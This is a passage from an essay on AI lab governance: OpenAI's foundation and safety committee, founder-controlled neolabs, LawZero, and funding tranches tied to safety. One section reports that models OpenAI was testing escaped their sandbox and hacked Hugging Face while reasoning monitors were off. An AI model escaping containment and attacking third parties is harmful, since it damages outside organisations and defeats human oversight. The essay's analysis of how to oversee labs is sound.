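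This is still much stronger than relying on the PBC statute alone. The attorneys general don't need to own shares to act, have no financial interest in releasing a model, and can demand information that outsiders never see. But they have many other duties and limited expertise in testing AI models. California can hire consultants at the foundation's expense only for reviewing major transactions that require the 21 days' notice, not for reviewing a disputed safety test.

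### Richer, and perhaps still in control

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) gave OpenAI's case for the restructuring. He wrote that the nonprofit still controlled the company and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Its stake made it one of the best-funded charities in the world and would grow with the business. The timing is a good argument for the restructuring, because under the old terms the nonprofit might have waited decades for its share of the profits, or never received it, and would have had little to spend on preparing for AGI in the meantime.

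Critics agree that the foundation has more to spend. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts the foundation's large stake as a benefit but calls the restructuring as a whole "a major loss for the public". The campaign objects in particular that removing the profit caps also removed a limit on investors' influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful.

The argument about control is mostly about the directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it wanted this overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both boards know what the company is doing, and the foundation would struggle to supervise a business it knew only through reports.

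But if the company's directors approved a reckless release, largely the same people would decide whether to replace them. California requires directors on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, provided by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. However, the nonprofit's board did try to do so with the November 2023 dismissal, which his criticism overlooks.

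The foundation's stake may also make it less willing to slow the company down. If a long pause reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a foundation with $130 billion of its stock would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Its directors are supposed to ignore this on questions of safety, and perhaps they would. But they could sincerely believe that the lost grants would harm humanity, which makes the conflict harder to recognise than one driven by greed.

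OpenAI's 2025 structure therefore depends heavily on what counts as a question of "safety and security". On everything else, directors have only the ordinary PBC duty. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates the two. How quickly to expand computing capacity, for instance, could be a business decision or a safety decision.

### How the foundation has spent its money

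The nonprofit did little in the several years before the restructuring. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit, and in 2024 it gave $7.6 million in grants (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

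When the restructuring closed, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes research on model safety and protection against biological threats. It set no time frame, according to WTOP News. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards that commitment and partly in other programmes (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take at least 25 years to spend. The foundation also hired heads for its main programmes, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience. In May it pledged $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026), which cites Reuters.

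One billion dollars is far more than the nonprofit had ever given away, but only about 0.8% of its $130 billion stake. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion here. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity.

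The slow start is partly excusable, because a new grantmaker needs staff and nearly all of this wealth is shares in an unlisted company, which the foundation can't easily sell. OpenAI confidentially filed for an IPO in June 2026 (Grinstein 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). After an IPO, the foundation could sell ordinary stock to fund grants while keeping the Class N shares that give it control.

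Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is about 23% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, so new share sales have probably diluted the original 26%. EyesOnOpenAI has questioned whether the original stake was large enough. In May 2026, it cited evidence from Musk's trial in asking Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed before any IPO.

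### How it has used its power over safety

There is some encouraging evidence that the safety committee is willing to delay a product. Kolter testified under oath at Musk's trial that it had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. But he didn't say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so we can't tell whether the committee would hold back a model that OpenAI urgently needed to sell.

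The committee's record is less clear on what happens before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's disclosures, describes several missed chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

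The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, which includes these decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation has dedicated staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company, although it has hired many people to make grants. The power to halt a release does little to prevent an accident during testing unless someone notices the danger and tells the committee.

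Not For Private Gain also complained that OpenAI had not named a second foundation-only director after ten months. OpenAI had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI features as a customer.

On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a director. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He and Kolter are the two foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, as Delaware required. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025,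 Christiano would not count, and one of the directors on both boards would have to leave the company's.

Christiano's appointment adds expertise and an independent voice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and that he was not endorsing its safety practices by joining.

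Bonta has since subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

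The lawsuit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither CBS nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under the 2025 memorandum, although the same court would hear one. The general laws may be easier to use. To show that directors had broken the mission-only rule, Bonta would need evidence of what they considered in making a decision, or proof that anyone had asked them to make one.

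## 2024 to 2026: new labs under founder control, and one nonprofit

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left the company in 2024 and later started their own labs. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Murati had briefly replaced him as chief executive. Neither has announced anything like OpenAI's nonprofit board or Anthropic's trust. As far as outsiders can tell, investors have let most founders of new labs keep control.

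### The size of the boom

The Economist's count of 29 neolabs and $23 billion in two years is the lowest of several. Singh adds that only slightly more than half of those labs had published any code, and that this was often just research demonstrations. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that invests in such labs, counts more than 40, with $40 billion between them. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, found 119 that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, most without revenue, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

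The Economist's and Leonis's totals probably differ mainly because they define "neolab" differently. Both average about $790 million per lab, so Leonis seems to have used a broader definition, which includes robotics and AI for science, rather than found better-funded companies. The funding is also highly concentrated. Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised about $8 billion, which would be a third of The Economist's total if that total includes all of it.

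GeekWire published a table of labs with no product on general sale. Together, the labs had raised about $30 billion and were valued at about $127 billion, more than four times as much.

### Why investors accepted founder control

Investors in these labs are mostly paying for people. Leonis compares pricing a neolab to an auction of researchers who have left large companies, where the price depends on who the founder is, who agrees to join and who else wants to invest. Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student, raised $180 million for Flapping Airplanes in January 2026 without a traditional pitch deck or an idea for a hit product, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. When several funds compete for the same founder, one that insists on control can easily lose the deal.

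Missing a deal can also cost a fund more than having no votes. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to fail to reach the frontier, but says that "the one that does may justify the entire portfolio". Suppose a fund puts $100 million into each of ten labs, nine lose everything, and the tenth returns 30 times the money. The fund has turned $1 billion into $3 billion. Board seats at the nine failures might have saved some of the $900 million, but if asking for a seat had kept the fund out of the tenth lab, it would have missed the $3 billion return.

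The right to dismiss a founder is of little use at these labs anyway. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and most of the staff threatened to leave with him. At a lab with 50 employees and no product, removing the founder might leave investors with a stake in little more than a contract for chips.

Biotechnology investors also fund years of research before there are any sales, but they usually keep more control over their money. Leonis points out that drug development gives them a series of tests, from preclinical work through three phases of trials to approval, and that each result changes the price of the next round. Because a regulator checks the results, investors can also promise money in instalments that depend on them. AI research has no comparable tests, and a neolab can raise its next round at a higher price largely because the last one was popular. An instalment could depend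 on a safety evaluation, but no neolab is publicly known to have agreed to such terms.

Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times complained that Murati's backers had agreed to "bake in zero control", according to Future Nexus. "Zero" may be an exaggeration, since venture investors usually still get preferred shares and some vetoes. But Radical Ventures itself warns of deals in which a large company hires a lab's staff and licenses its work, leaving the investors with little. An investor without votes or a suitable veto would struggle to stop such a deal.

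### Money that returns as chip purchases

None of these labs has published how much of its headline total arrives in stages, or as computing power rather than cash. The share tied to compute is probably large. Radical Ventures says that compute typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, that supply deals with chip makers and cloud companies have become a standard part of financing, and that Nvidia invests in these labs more often than any venture firm.

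In July 2026, for example, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the lab access to its new Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The companies did not disclose the amount, but CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* cites a Reuters figure of $5 billion. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, SSI will probably repay the money by buying Nvidia's processors.

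If SSI spent all $5 billion that way, Nvidia would get its cash back as revenue and keep the shares. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion to make. Nvidia would also forgo selling them to someone else, which matters when chips are scarce. Still, it would acquire $5 billion of shares much more cheaply than a venture fund could, which helps explain why it can be less concerned about voting rights.

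Some labs rent their computing hardware. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports that Reflection AI, which is building open models, pays $150 million a month for machines on SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus. At that rate, the $4.6 billion it has raised would last about 30 months if it spent nothing on anything else. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor. Even if Reflection's founders held every vote in their company, they would still depend on Elon Musk's willingness to keep renting to them.

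### Four labs compared

The table compares three labs under founder control with LawZero, a nonprofit started by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

| | Money raised | Legal form | Votes | Written safety commitments | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | Corporation; no PBC status announced | Not public | Safety will stay ahead of capabilities; no published test | None known |
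| Thinking Machines Lab | At least $2 billion | PBC, according to news reports | Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of the board | General aims, such as safer and more reliable AI | Large stockholders at most |
| xAI | Over $30 billion before SpaceX bought it | Benefit corporation until 2024; now part of SpaceX | Musk controls SpaceX | Risk management framework, 2025 | Regulators; SpaceX's stockholders |
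| LawZero | About $30 million from donors, then C$300 million from governments | Nonprofit | No shares | Its mission of building safe AI | Its funders, on terms that are not public |

### Safe Superintelligence and commercial pressure

Safe Superintelligence promises on its website that its business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It plans to build one product, a safe superintelligence, without selling weaker models along the way. According to i-SCOOP, this means it has no consumer assistant or business service to pay for the research. This removes one source of pressure, because a lab with no customers loses no sales when it holds a model back and has no product launches to rush.

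A lab without revenue depends entirely on its investors. When SSI launched, Hetzner (2024) noted that the founders had not explained how they would earn investors a return or whether they would cap it. Sutskever has at least been candid with investors about the risk. According to Mint, he said on a podcast in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them, but he did not promise a breakthrough or revenue.

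SSI may need that patience for a long time. FutureSearch forecasts that it will first have a frontier model in April 2031, with a range of November 2027 to July 2039. The median forecast for its total fundraising by the end of 2028 is $12.5 billion, about $4.5 billion more than it has raised so far. If these forecasts are roughly right, SSI will have to raise money several more times before it has a frontier model to release or withhold.

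Globes wrote in 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected SSI to launch its first language model within days. This is weak evidence, because the article gives no source for the pressure and repeats some fairly wild rumours about the model. But one would expect such pressure on a lab with famous investors and no sales.

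As founder, Sutskever can also revise the part of the plan that is supposed to insulate SSI, and no outsider is known to have a say. He said on the same podcast that he could see reasons to release systems gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it, and he may well be right.

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and failed, which is the best evidence in favour of founder control at the lab. A board of venture investors might have found it hard to refuse such an offer for a company about a year old. The votes behind the refusal are not public, so we can't be sure that Sutskever's control was the reason. His control also didn't prevent Meta from hiring his co-founder Daniel Gross, who had been running the company, and Sutskever then became chief executive.

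Outsiders would find it very difficult to tell whether SSI was keeping its promise that safety will "always" remain ahead of capabilities, because it has published no research and no way of measuring either. Nvidia got "rare access" to the research before investing, but it was deciding whether to buy shares and sell chips, not auditing SSI's safety. Alphabet is another investor that sells SSI computing power, and Reuters could not determine the terms of either company's first investment in 2025 (*Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*).

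### Thinking Machines Lab and the extra board vote

Murati's lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led the round and Nvidia, Cisco and AMD joined it, according to Digital Watch's *Thinking Machines Lab raises $2bn to build safer AI*. The deal reportedly gives Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. With four other directors, she would have five votes to their four, and she would keep her majority even if investors added more directors.

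Delaware law lets a company's charter give one director more votes than the others. These extra votes protect a founder better than supervoting shares do, because selling more shares doesn't dilute them. But stockholders can normally still replace directors, so Murati's position also depends on who controls the stockholders' vote. The lab has not published the terms governing that vote or said what happens to her extra board votes if she leaves.

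Murati's extra votes may matter more against her colleagues than against investors. An investment of $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation buys about a sixth of a company, if the valuation includes the new money, so the founders and staff would have kept most of the shares even without special terms. With the extra votes, her co-founders can't outvote her on the board even if they all side with the investors.

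Murati's colleagues can still leave. In January 2026 the lab parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI with two colleagues, including another co-founder. Thinking Machines survived and later released a model, Inkling, so the episode was much less serious than the threatened mass departure from OpenAI in 2023. But researchers who disagree with a founder at a lab like this have few options besides leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks of Anthropic "who actually gets to say no?" On the board of Thinking Machines, Murati apparently has that power.

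Digital Watch says the lab aims to make AI safer and more reliable and to publish its science. News reports also describe it as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Both are to its credit, but a PBC's directors decide how to balance profit against the public interest, and at this lab one director can decide the result.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, whose law on such companies resembles Delaware's. By 9 May 2024 xAI had given up that status, according to state records that CNBC obtained in 2025. It announced a $6 billion funding round later that month. There is no public evidence that the investors asked for the change.

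Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused it of abandoning its founding mission for profit, was still before a California court at the time. xAI's situation was different because Musk had not promised its investors or donors that it would be a charity. Still, xAI's legal duty to the public lasted only about fourteen months, and few people outside the company noticed for another year that it had ended.

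In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company. Musk ran all three. SpaceX then went public in an offering that The Straits Times said "concentrated power with Musk". Each deal gave xAI access to more money without giving any outsider the power to overrule Musk on safety.

His record on written commitments is mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to publish policies for severe AI risks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. The final policy appeared in August, three months late. xAI faced some criticism for this modest delay but no other consequences, and no investor is known to have objected.

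Governments had more effect. In January 2026 xAI's Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. California's attorney general opened an investigation, regulators in several other countries also acted, and xAI restricted the feature. SpaceX's listing has probably also made it riskier to mislead the public, because investors and securities regulators can sue over false statements, though they ordinarily can't sue a truthful company for taking too much risk with other people's safety.

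### The labs launched in 2026

Newer rounds don't seem to carry more governance terms. Mirendil is a good test because large labs' safety policies treat its subject, AI that can improve AI, as a serious risk. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025 to build AI that does the work of an AI researcher, which they plan to sell to other organisations. Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led the first round and Nvidia joined. Mirendil has not publicly announced any special voting terms or outside check on how it will handle the risk.

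Flapping Airplanes works on training models with less data and computing power. Index Ventures and Lux Capital led its $1 billion round, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. *Neolabs* describes the technology and the investors at length but mentions no governance terms. Cheaper training could make capable models available to many more developers, including careless ones, so a policy on what to publish would be useful.

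Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop chose PBC status, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* reports that Radical Ventures led its seed round in December 2026. Nothing more is public about the founders' votes or the company's safety commitments.

Some of these labs may have stricter terms in unreleased documents, since private companies have no general duty to publish their agreements with investors. But a commitment can't reassure outsiders who don't know about it, and a founder who had accepted a real constraint would have good reasons to advertise it, particularly to safety-minded recruits.

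### Whether founder control protects safety

The case for founder control is that investors want a return, and a long pause may ruin it. If they can replace the chief executive, a founder who holds back a dangerous model may lose the job to someone who will release it. A founder with a secure majority can refuse to release it, accept a lower valuation and explain the decision later. SSI's refusal to sell to Meta fits this argument, and a founder who cares a great deal about safety would be much more secure in the job with a board vote like Murati's.

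The same votes protect a founder who has changed their mind. If a founder owned 20% of a lab worth $32 billion, a pause that halved its value would cost that founder $3.2 billion on paper. Most venture funds would lose far less, and they have other investments. The founder may also badly want to be the first to build superintelligence, a motive ordinary investors don't have.

Founder control therefore reduces the risk that investors will overrule a careful founder, but increases the risk that nobody can overrule a careless one. Which risk is greater depends on the founder, whom outsiders have to judge years ahead. Musk was warning about AI before most of his rivals, and Altman helped write OpenAI's founding promises, but a donor who knew this in 2015 could not have predicted much about how their companies would behave ten years later.

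Even a careful founder with voting control still needs money for chips, so that control protects safety commitments best just after a large funding round, when there is little financial pressure to weaken them.

A founder who controls a lab could protect its safety commitments by giving up some of that control. The charter could require an outside body's consent before the lab changes its safety policy, or let a trust elect some directors, an arrangement Anthropic's investors accepted in 2021. This would be easiest to arrange at the first funding round, when the founder has the most bargaining power. Investors who accepted Murati's board terms, or backed Spector without a product, would probably have accepted a safety clause. So if neolabs lack such terms, we should mostly blame the founders' choices rather than investors' resistance.

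Current law does not fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek penalties if they don't follow it. But a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SpaceX easily passes that threshold, so the law should cover xAI. A lab that sells nothing would be exempt from these requirements even if it trained one of the most capable models. Smaller frontier developers do have to report serious incidents and publish some information when they release a model, but SSI plans not to release one for years.

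### LawZero and its two governments

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor other AI systems and stop them from doing harm. LawZero has no shares, so nobody can buy control of it, and it doesn't need to beat a rival's product to survive. It says it chose the nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures".

In September 2026, LawZero secured C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from the Canadian and German governments, BetaKit reported. That is about seven times the roughly US$30 million it raised from donors at its launch, but only about four days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. LawZero may not need to match that spending, because a system that checks other models could be smaller than they are. But the money would not pay for a frontier model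 of its own if Bengio decided he needed one.

The governments' conditions are not public. LawZero's plans show some of what the governments receive, including an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". These are ordinary aims for a government spending public money, and none conflicts with safety research.

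The form of the payment matters because Canada's federal rules distinguish a grant, which the recipient need not account for in detail, from a contribution, which the government can audit and make conditional on results. If LawZero has a contribution agreement that pays in instalments, officials could use each one to ask for more work for domestic companies, early access for their security services, or a delay in publishing research that might help a rival country. There is no sign that either government has done so, but LawZero would find such requests harder to refuse after expanding to Berlin and signing contracts for computing power than it would have in 2025.

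Having two government funders helps somewhat, because LawZero could lose one and keep part of its budget. Neither is known to profit if LawZero releases something quickly. By contrast, FutureSearch reports that Britain's Sovereign AI fund joined Sequoia, Nvidia and Google in the $1.1 billion seed round of Ineffable Intelligence, a lab founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. A government that owns shares in a lab gains when their price rises, which gives it a conflict of interest if it also has to regulate the lab.

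### Donors whose money comes from AI

LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which also included Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Coefficient's grants. So some of the people who funded an alternative to the frontier labs also stood to gain if Anthropic succeeded.

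That doesn't make the donors lenient toward AI companies. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Without donors who had made money in technology, OpenAI might have had few qualified outsiders to call.

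The dependence may soon become much greater. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI complete their share offerings. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reports. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

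How serious this is depends on how much of a donor's money is in one lab's shares. Take a foundation with $10 billion that gives away 5% a year, or $500 million. If 80% of its money is in one lab's shares and they fall by 40% after a long safety pause, the foundation is left with $6.8 billion and its annual giving drops to $340 million. Groups that had successfully argued for the pause could lose about a third of their funding as a result. If only 10% of the foundation's money is in those shares, its annual giving drops only to $480 million.

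A group that depends on one lab's founders for its budget may hesitate to publish a damaging report about that lab, even if the share price is holding up and the founders would never punish it. A promise not to interfere can't fully remove this problem, because the group can't be sure the donor will keep it. Multi-year grants paid in advance would help more, as would selling the shares early and putting the money into a fund whose trustees have no connection with the lab. Anthropic's listing makes selling easier, though a donor who expects the price to keep rising will be tempted to wait.

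## 2025 and 2026: pledge funds and pooled compute for new labs

Few founders of new labs have given outsiders any power to enforce their safety commitments, and an investor who asks for it risks losing the deal to someone who doesn't. Investors and donors might do better if they agreed on terms first, jointly pledged a large sum, and offered it to any lab that accepted the terms. There is no public record of anyone funding a frontier lab this way, although the financial tools are familiar. In 2026 a company called AMP began pooling money and computing power for smaller labs, apparently without safety terms.

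### Three ways to promise money

A pledge fund is the loosest arrangement. Its backers tell an organiser roughly how much they would like to invest, and the organiser looks for deals. Each backer then decides whether to join each deal, pays only if it joins, and can usually decline without penalty.

In an ordinary venture fund, backers sign a partnership agreement that commits them to a fixed sum. The manager chooses the investments and collects the money through capital calls, typically with a week or two's notice. Backers can't refuse a call just because they dislike the investment, though some negotiate a right to sit out investments that would break the law or their own written policies.

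A backer that misses a capital call may forfeit part of its stake or have to sell it to the others at a discount. Delaware's partnership law expressly allows such penalties, so a fund manager can collect promised money far more reliably than OpenAI could have collected its donors' pledges. But the penalties deter a backer only if its stake is still worth something. A backer that has paid $100 million into a successful fund will hesitate to forfeit half its stake, but one whose stake has become worthless may prefer to risk a lawsuit.

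An assurance contract addresses a different worry, that a backer will pay but too few others will. Pledges fall due only if the total reaches a threshold by a set date. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variation called a dominant assurance contract. If the total misses the threshold, the organiser pays everyone who pledged. People who might have waited to see what others did have a reason to sign, because they get either the project they wanted or some money.

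### Ten backers and a $2 billion lab

Suppose a new lab needs $2 billion and ten backers pledge $250 million each. If two default, the lab still receives the $2 billion it needs, but if three default, it receives $1.75 billion and can't pay for everything it planned.

If each of the ten backers has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the chance that three or more default and leave the lab short is about 7%. Adding an eleventh backer would cut the chance of a shortfall to about 2%. In a pledge fund, where backers can decline, each of the ten might have a 20% chance of dropping out, and the lab would then fall short about a third of the time.

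These figures are too optimistic, because AI investors tend to get into trouble at the same time. If there is a 10% chance of a crash in which every backer defaults, adding an eleventh backer doesn't reduce that risk. The lab would do better to find backers whose wealth doesn't depend on AI shares, or to have its backers put the money in escrow at the start. Few investors would like the second option, since they would lose the use of their money for years.

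An assurance contract could set the threshold at the full $2.5 billion, so that nobody owes anything unless all ten backers sign, and the lab starts with its margin intact. In Tabarrok's version, the organiser might also promise each signatory $5 million if the round fails. A backer who likes the lab on these terms does better by signing whatever the others do, because its signature completes the round if the other nine sign, and it collects $5 million if they don't. The organiser would owe at most $45 million, if nine signed and one didn't. A foundation that wanted such a lab to exist could offer this guarantee, and would pay nothing if the round succeeded.

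The reasoning is weaker if the round can succeed without every backer, since some may then hope to benefit from a safer lab that others fund, though they would get no shares. The organiser would also have to check that signatories could pay, or the $5 million would attract people counting on the round to fail.

### Who can stop paying, and why

Backers' right to decline is most dangerous to a lab that keeps its safety commitments. If the lab holds back a model that failed a safety test and the lab's value falls, the backers of a pledge fund can decline to fund the next round, and many probably would. Backers of an ordinary fund must still provide money when the manager calls for it, but the manager doesn't have to spend it on this lab. The lab is protected only if the fund has separately agreed to pay it on fixed dates.

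Backers should have a clear right to stop paying if the lab breaks a safety commitment, but not if its commercial results disappoint them. Amazon's planned instalments to Anthropic are structured in nearly the opposite way, since they depend on Anthropic's expansion.

### What backers could require

A change to the lab's charter is the easiest condition to check, because outsiders can order a copy from the State of Delaware, as AI Lab Watch did with Anthropic's. Backers could withhold all payment until the lab had filed a charter that requires an independent body to approve any weakening of its safety policy. A charter also binds people who buy shares later.

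Charter terms don't help much if nobody can tell whether the lab is following them, so backers would also want independent audits. The fund should choose and pay the auditor, because a lab that chooses its own can find a lenient one. The auditor also needs specific questions, such as whether the lab ran the tests it had promised and whether it released a model that failed one. An auditor with access to the records can usually answer those, while people could argue at length about whether the lab is safe.

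Other conditions protect the lab from its backers. Backers could accept shares that don't let them vote for directors, and agree to sell only to buyers who accept the same limits. Such limits can outlast the original investor, as they did with FTX's Anthropic shares. However, a backer with no votes at all couldn't stop the lab from removing its safety clause. A reasonable compromise is to give backers a veto over changes to the clause, but no say over directors or strategy. Shares with these limits would be harder to sell, so backers would presumably want to pay less for them.

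Finally, backers could pay in tranches, releasing each one only after a clean audit. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring showed that labs respond to money tied to governance. Its investors wanted ordinary shares without profit caps, but safety-minded backers could also write clauses that tie their funding to governance.

### How much the threat is worth

How strongly does the threat of losing a tranche bind a lab? A simple rule gives a rough idea. The lab has a financial reason to keep its promise as long as

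gain from breaking the promise < p × (1 − r) × B

Here p is the chance that the backers detect the breach, B is the benefit to the lab of the money it has not yet drawn, and r is the share of that money that rival investors would replace.

If the $2 billion lab receives its money in four tranches of $500 million, $1.5 billion is still to come after the first. Suppose each undrawn dollar is worth a dollar to the lab, the backers have a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and rival backers would replace 80% of the money. The lab's expected loss from breaking its promise is then 0.5 × 0.2 × $1.5 billion, or $150 million. If breaking the promise would bring in more than that, the threat of withholding the remaining tranches isn't enough to deter the lab.

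| Tranches paid | Money still to come | Limit if rivals would replace 80% | Limit if rivals would replace 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $600 million |
| Two | $1 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
| Three | $500 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Four | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

$150 million is a small sum for a frontier lab. Reflection AI pays about that much each month to rent its machines, and Anthropic took in more than that per day in the third quarter of 2026. A threat of this size might persuade a lab to finish a round of testing, but probably not to withhold its best model for half a year.

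Even if better audits made the backers certain to detect a breach, the limit would only double, to $300 million. Reducing the replaceable share from 80% to 60% would also double it.

Money for well-known founders now seems very easy to replace. Anjney Midha, who founded AMP and was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, told the technology talk show TBPN in 2026 that he had called 22 friends about Anthropic's seed round and 21 had refused. He said he now makes two calls and is offered three times as much money as a round needs. Midha has an interest in describing his deals as popular, but the size of recent rounds supports his account. If investors offer that much more than a round needs, a lab that loses its safety-minded backers could replace them all.

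An individual refusal therefore achieves little. One commenter on the forum thread *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round to avoid signaling that starting another AI lab was a good idea. The commenter thought Anthropic had invited people concerned about AI safety partly for the implicit endorsement. Anthropic raised its $124 million anyway. If the commenter is right, though, those investors could offer an endorsement that ordinary funds could not, and they might have got more in return by bargaining as a group.

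The rule also rests on the optimistic assumption that the backers would carry out their threat. If the lab's value has risen, they give up a large profit by refusing to pay, as SoftBank would have done with its last instalment to OpenAI. If they would withhold the money only half the time, the $150 million limit drops to $75 million. It would help if a failed audit stopped payment automatically unless an independent body waived the stop.

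The last row of the table is a harder problem, because a lab that has received all its money has nothing left to lose under this rule. It may reach that point just as its models become dangerous. Backers could hold some money back for many years, but an AI lab spends its money quickly and would resist. Backers could also ask the founders to put some shares in escrow, to be forfeited to a charity after a serious breach. This penalty would grow with the lab's value. But it wouldn't deter founders who thought winning the race mattered more than their shares, and founders might find it easier than expected to persuade an arbitrator that a breach was minor.

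### Proposals to tie funding to safety

The forum post *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* comes close to proposing safety tranches. Labs would accept automatic checks on their work, built into hardware, in exchange for faster access to larger tranches of capital and cheaper insurance. The checks would use secure areas of a chip that can prove which program ran there, and cryptographic proofs that establish a fact without revealing the underlying data. If they worked, they would considerably raise the chance of detecting violations. The post does not name a fund or an amount.

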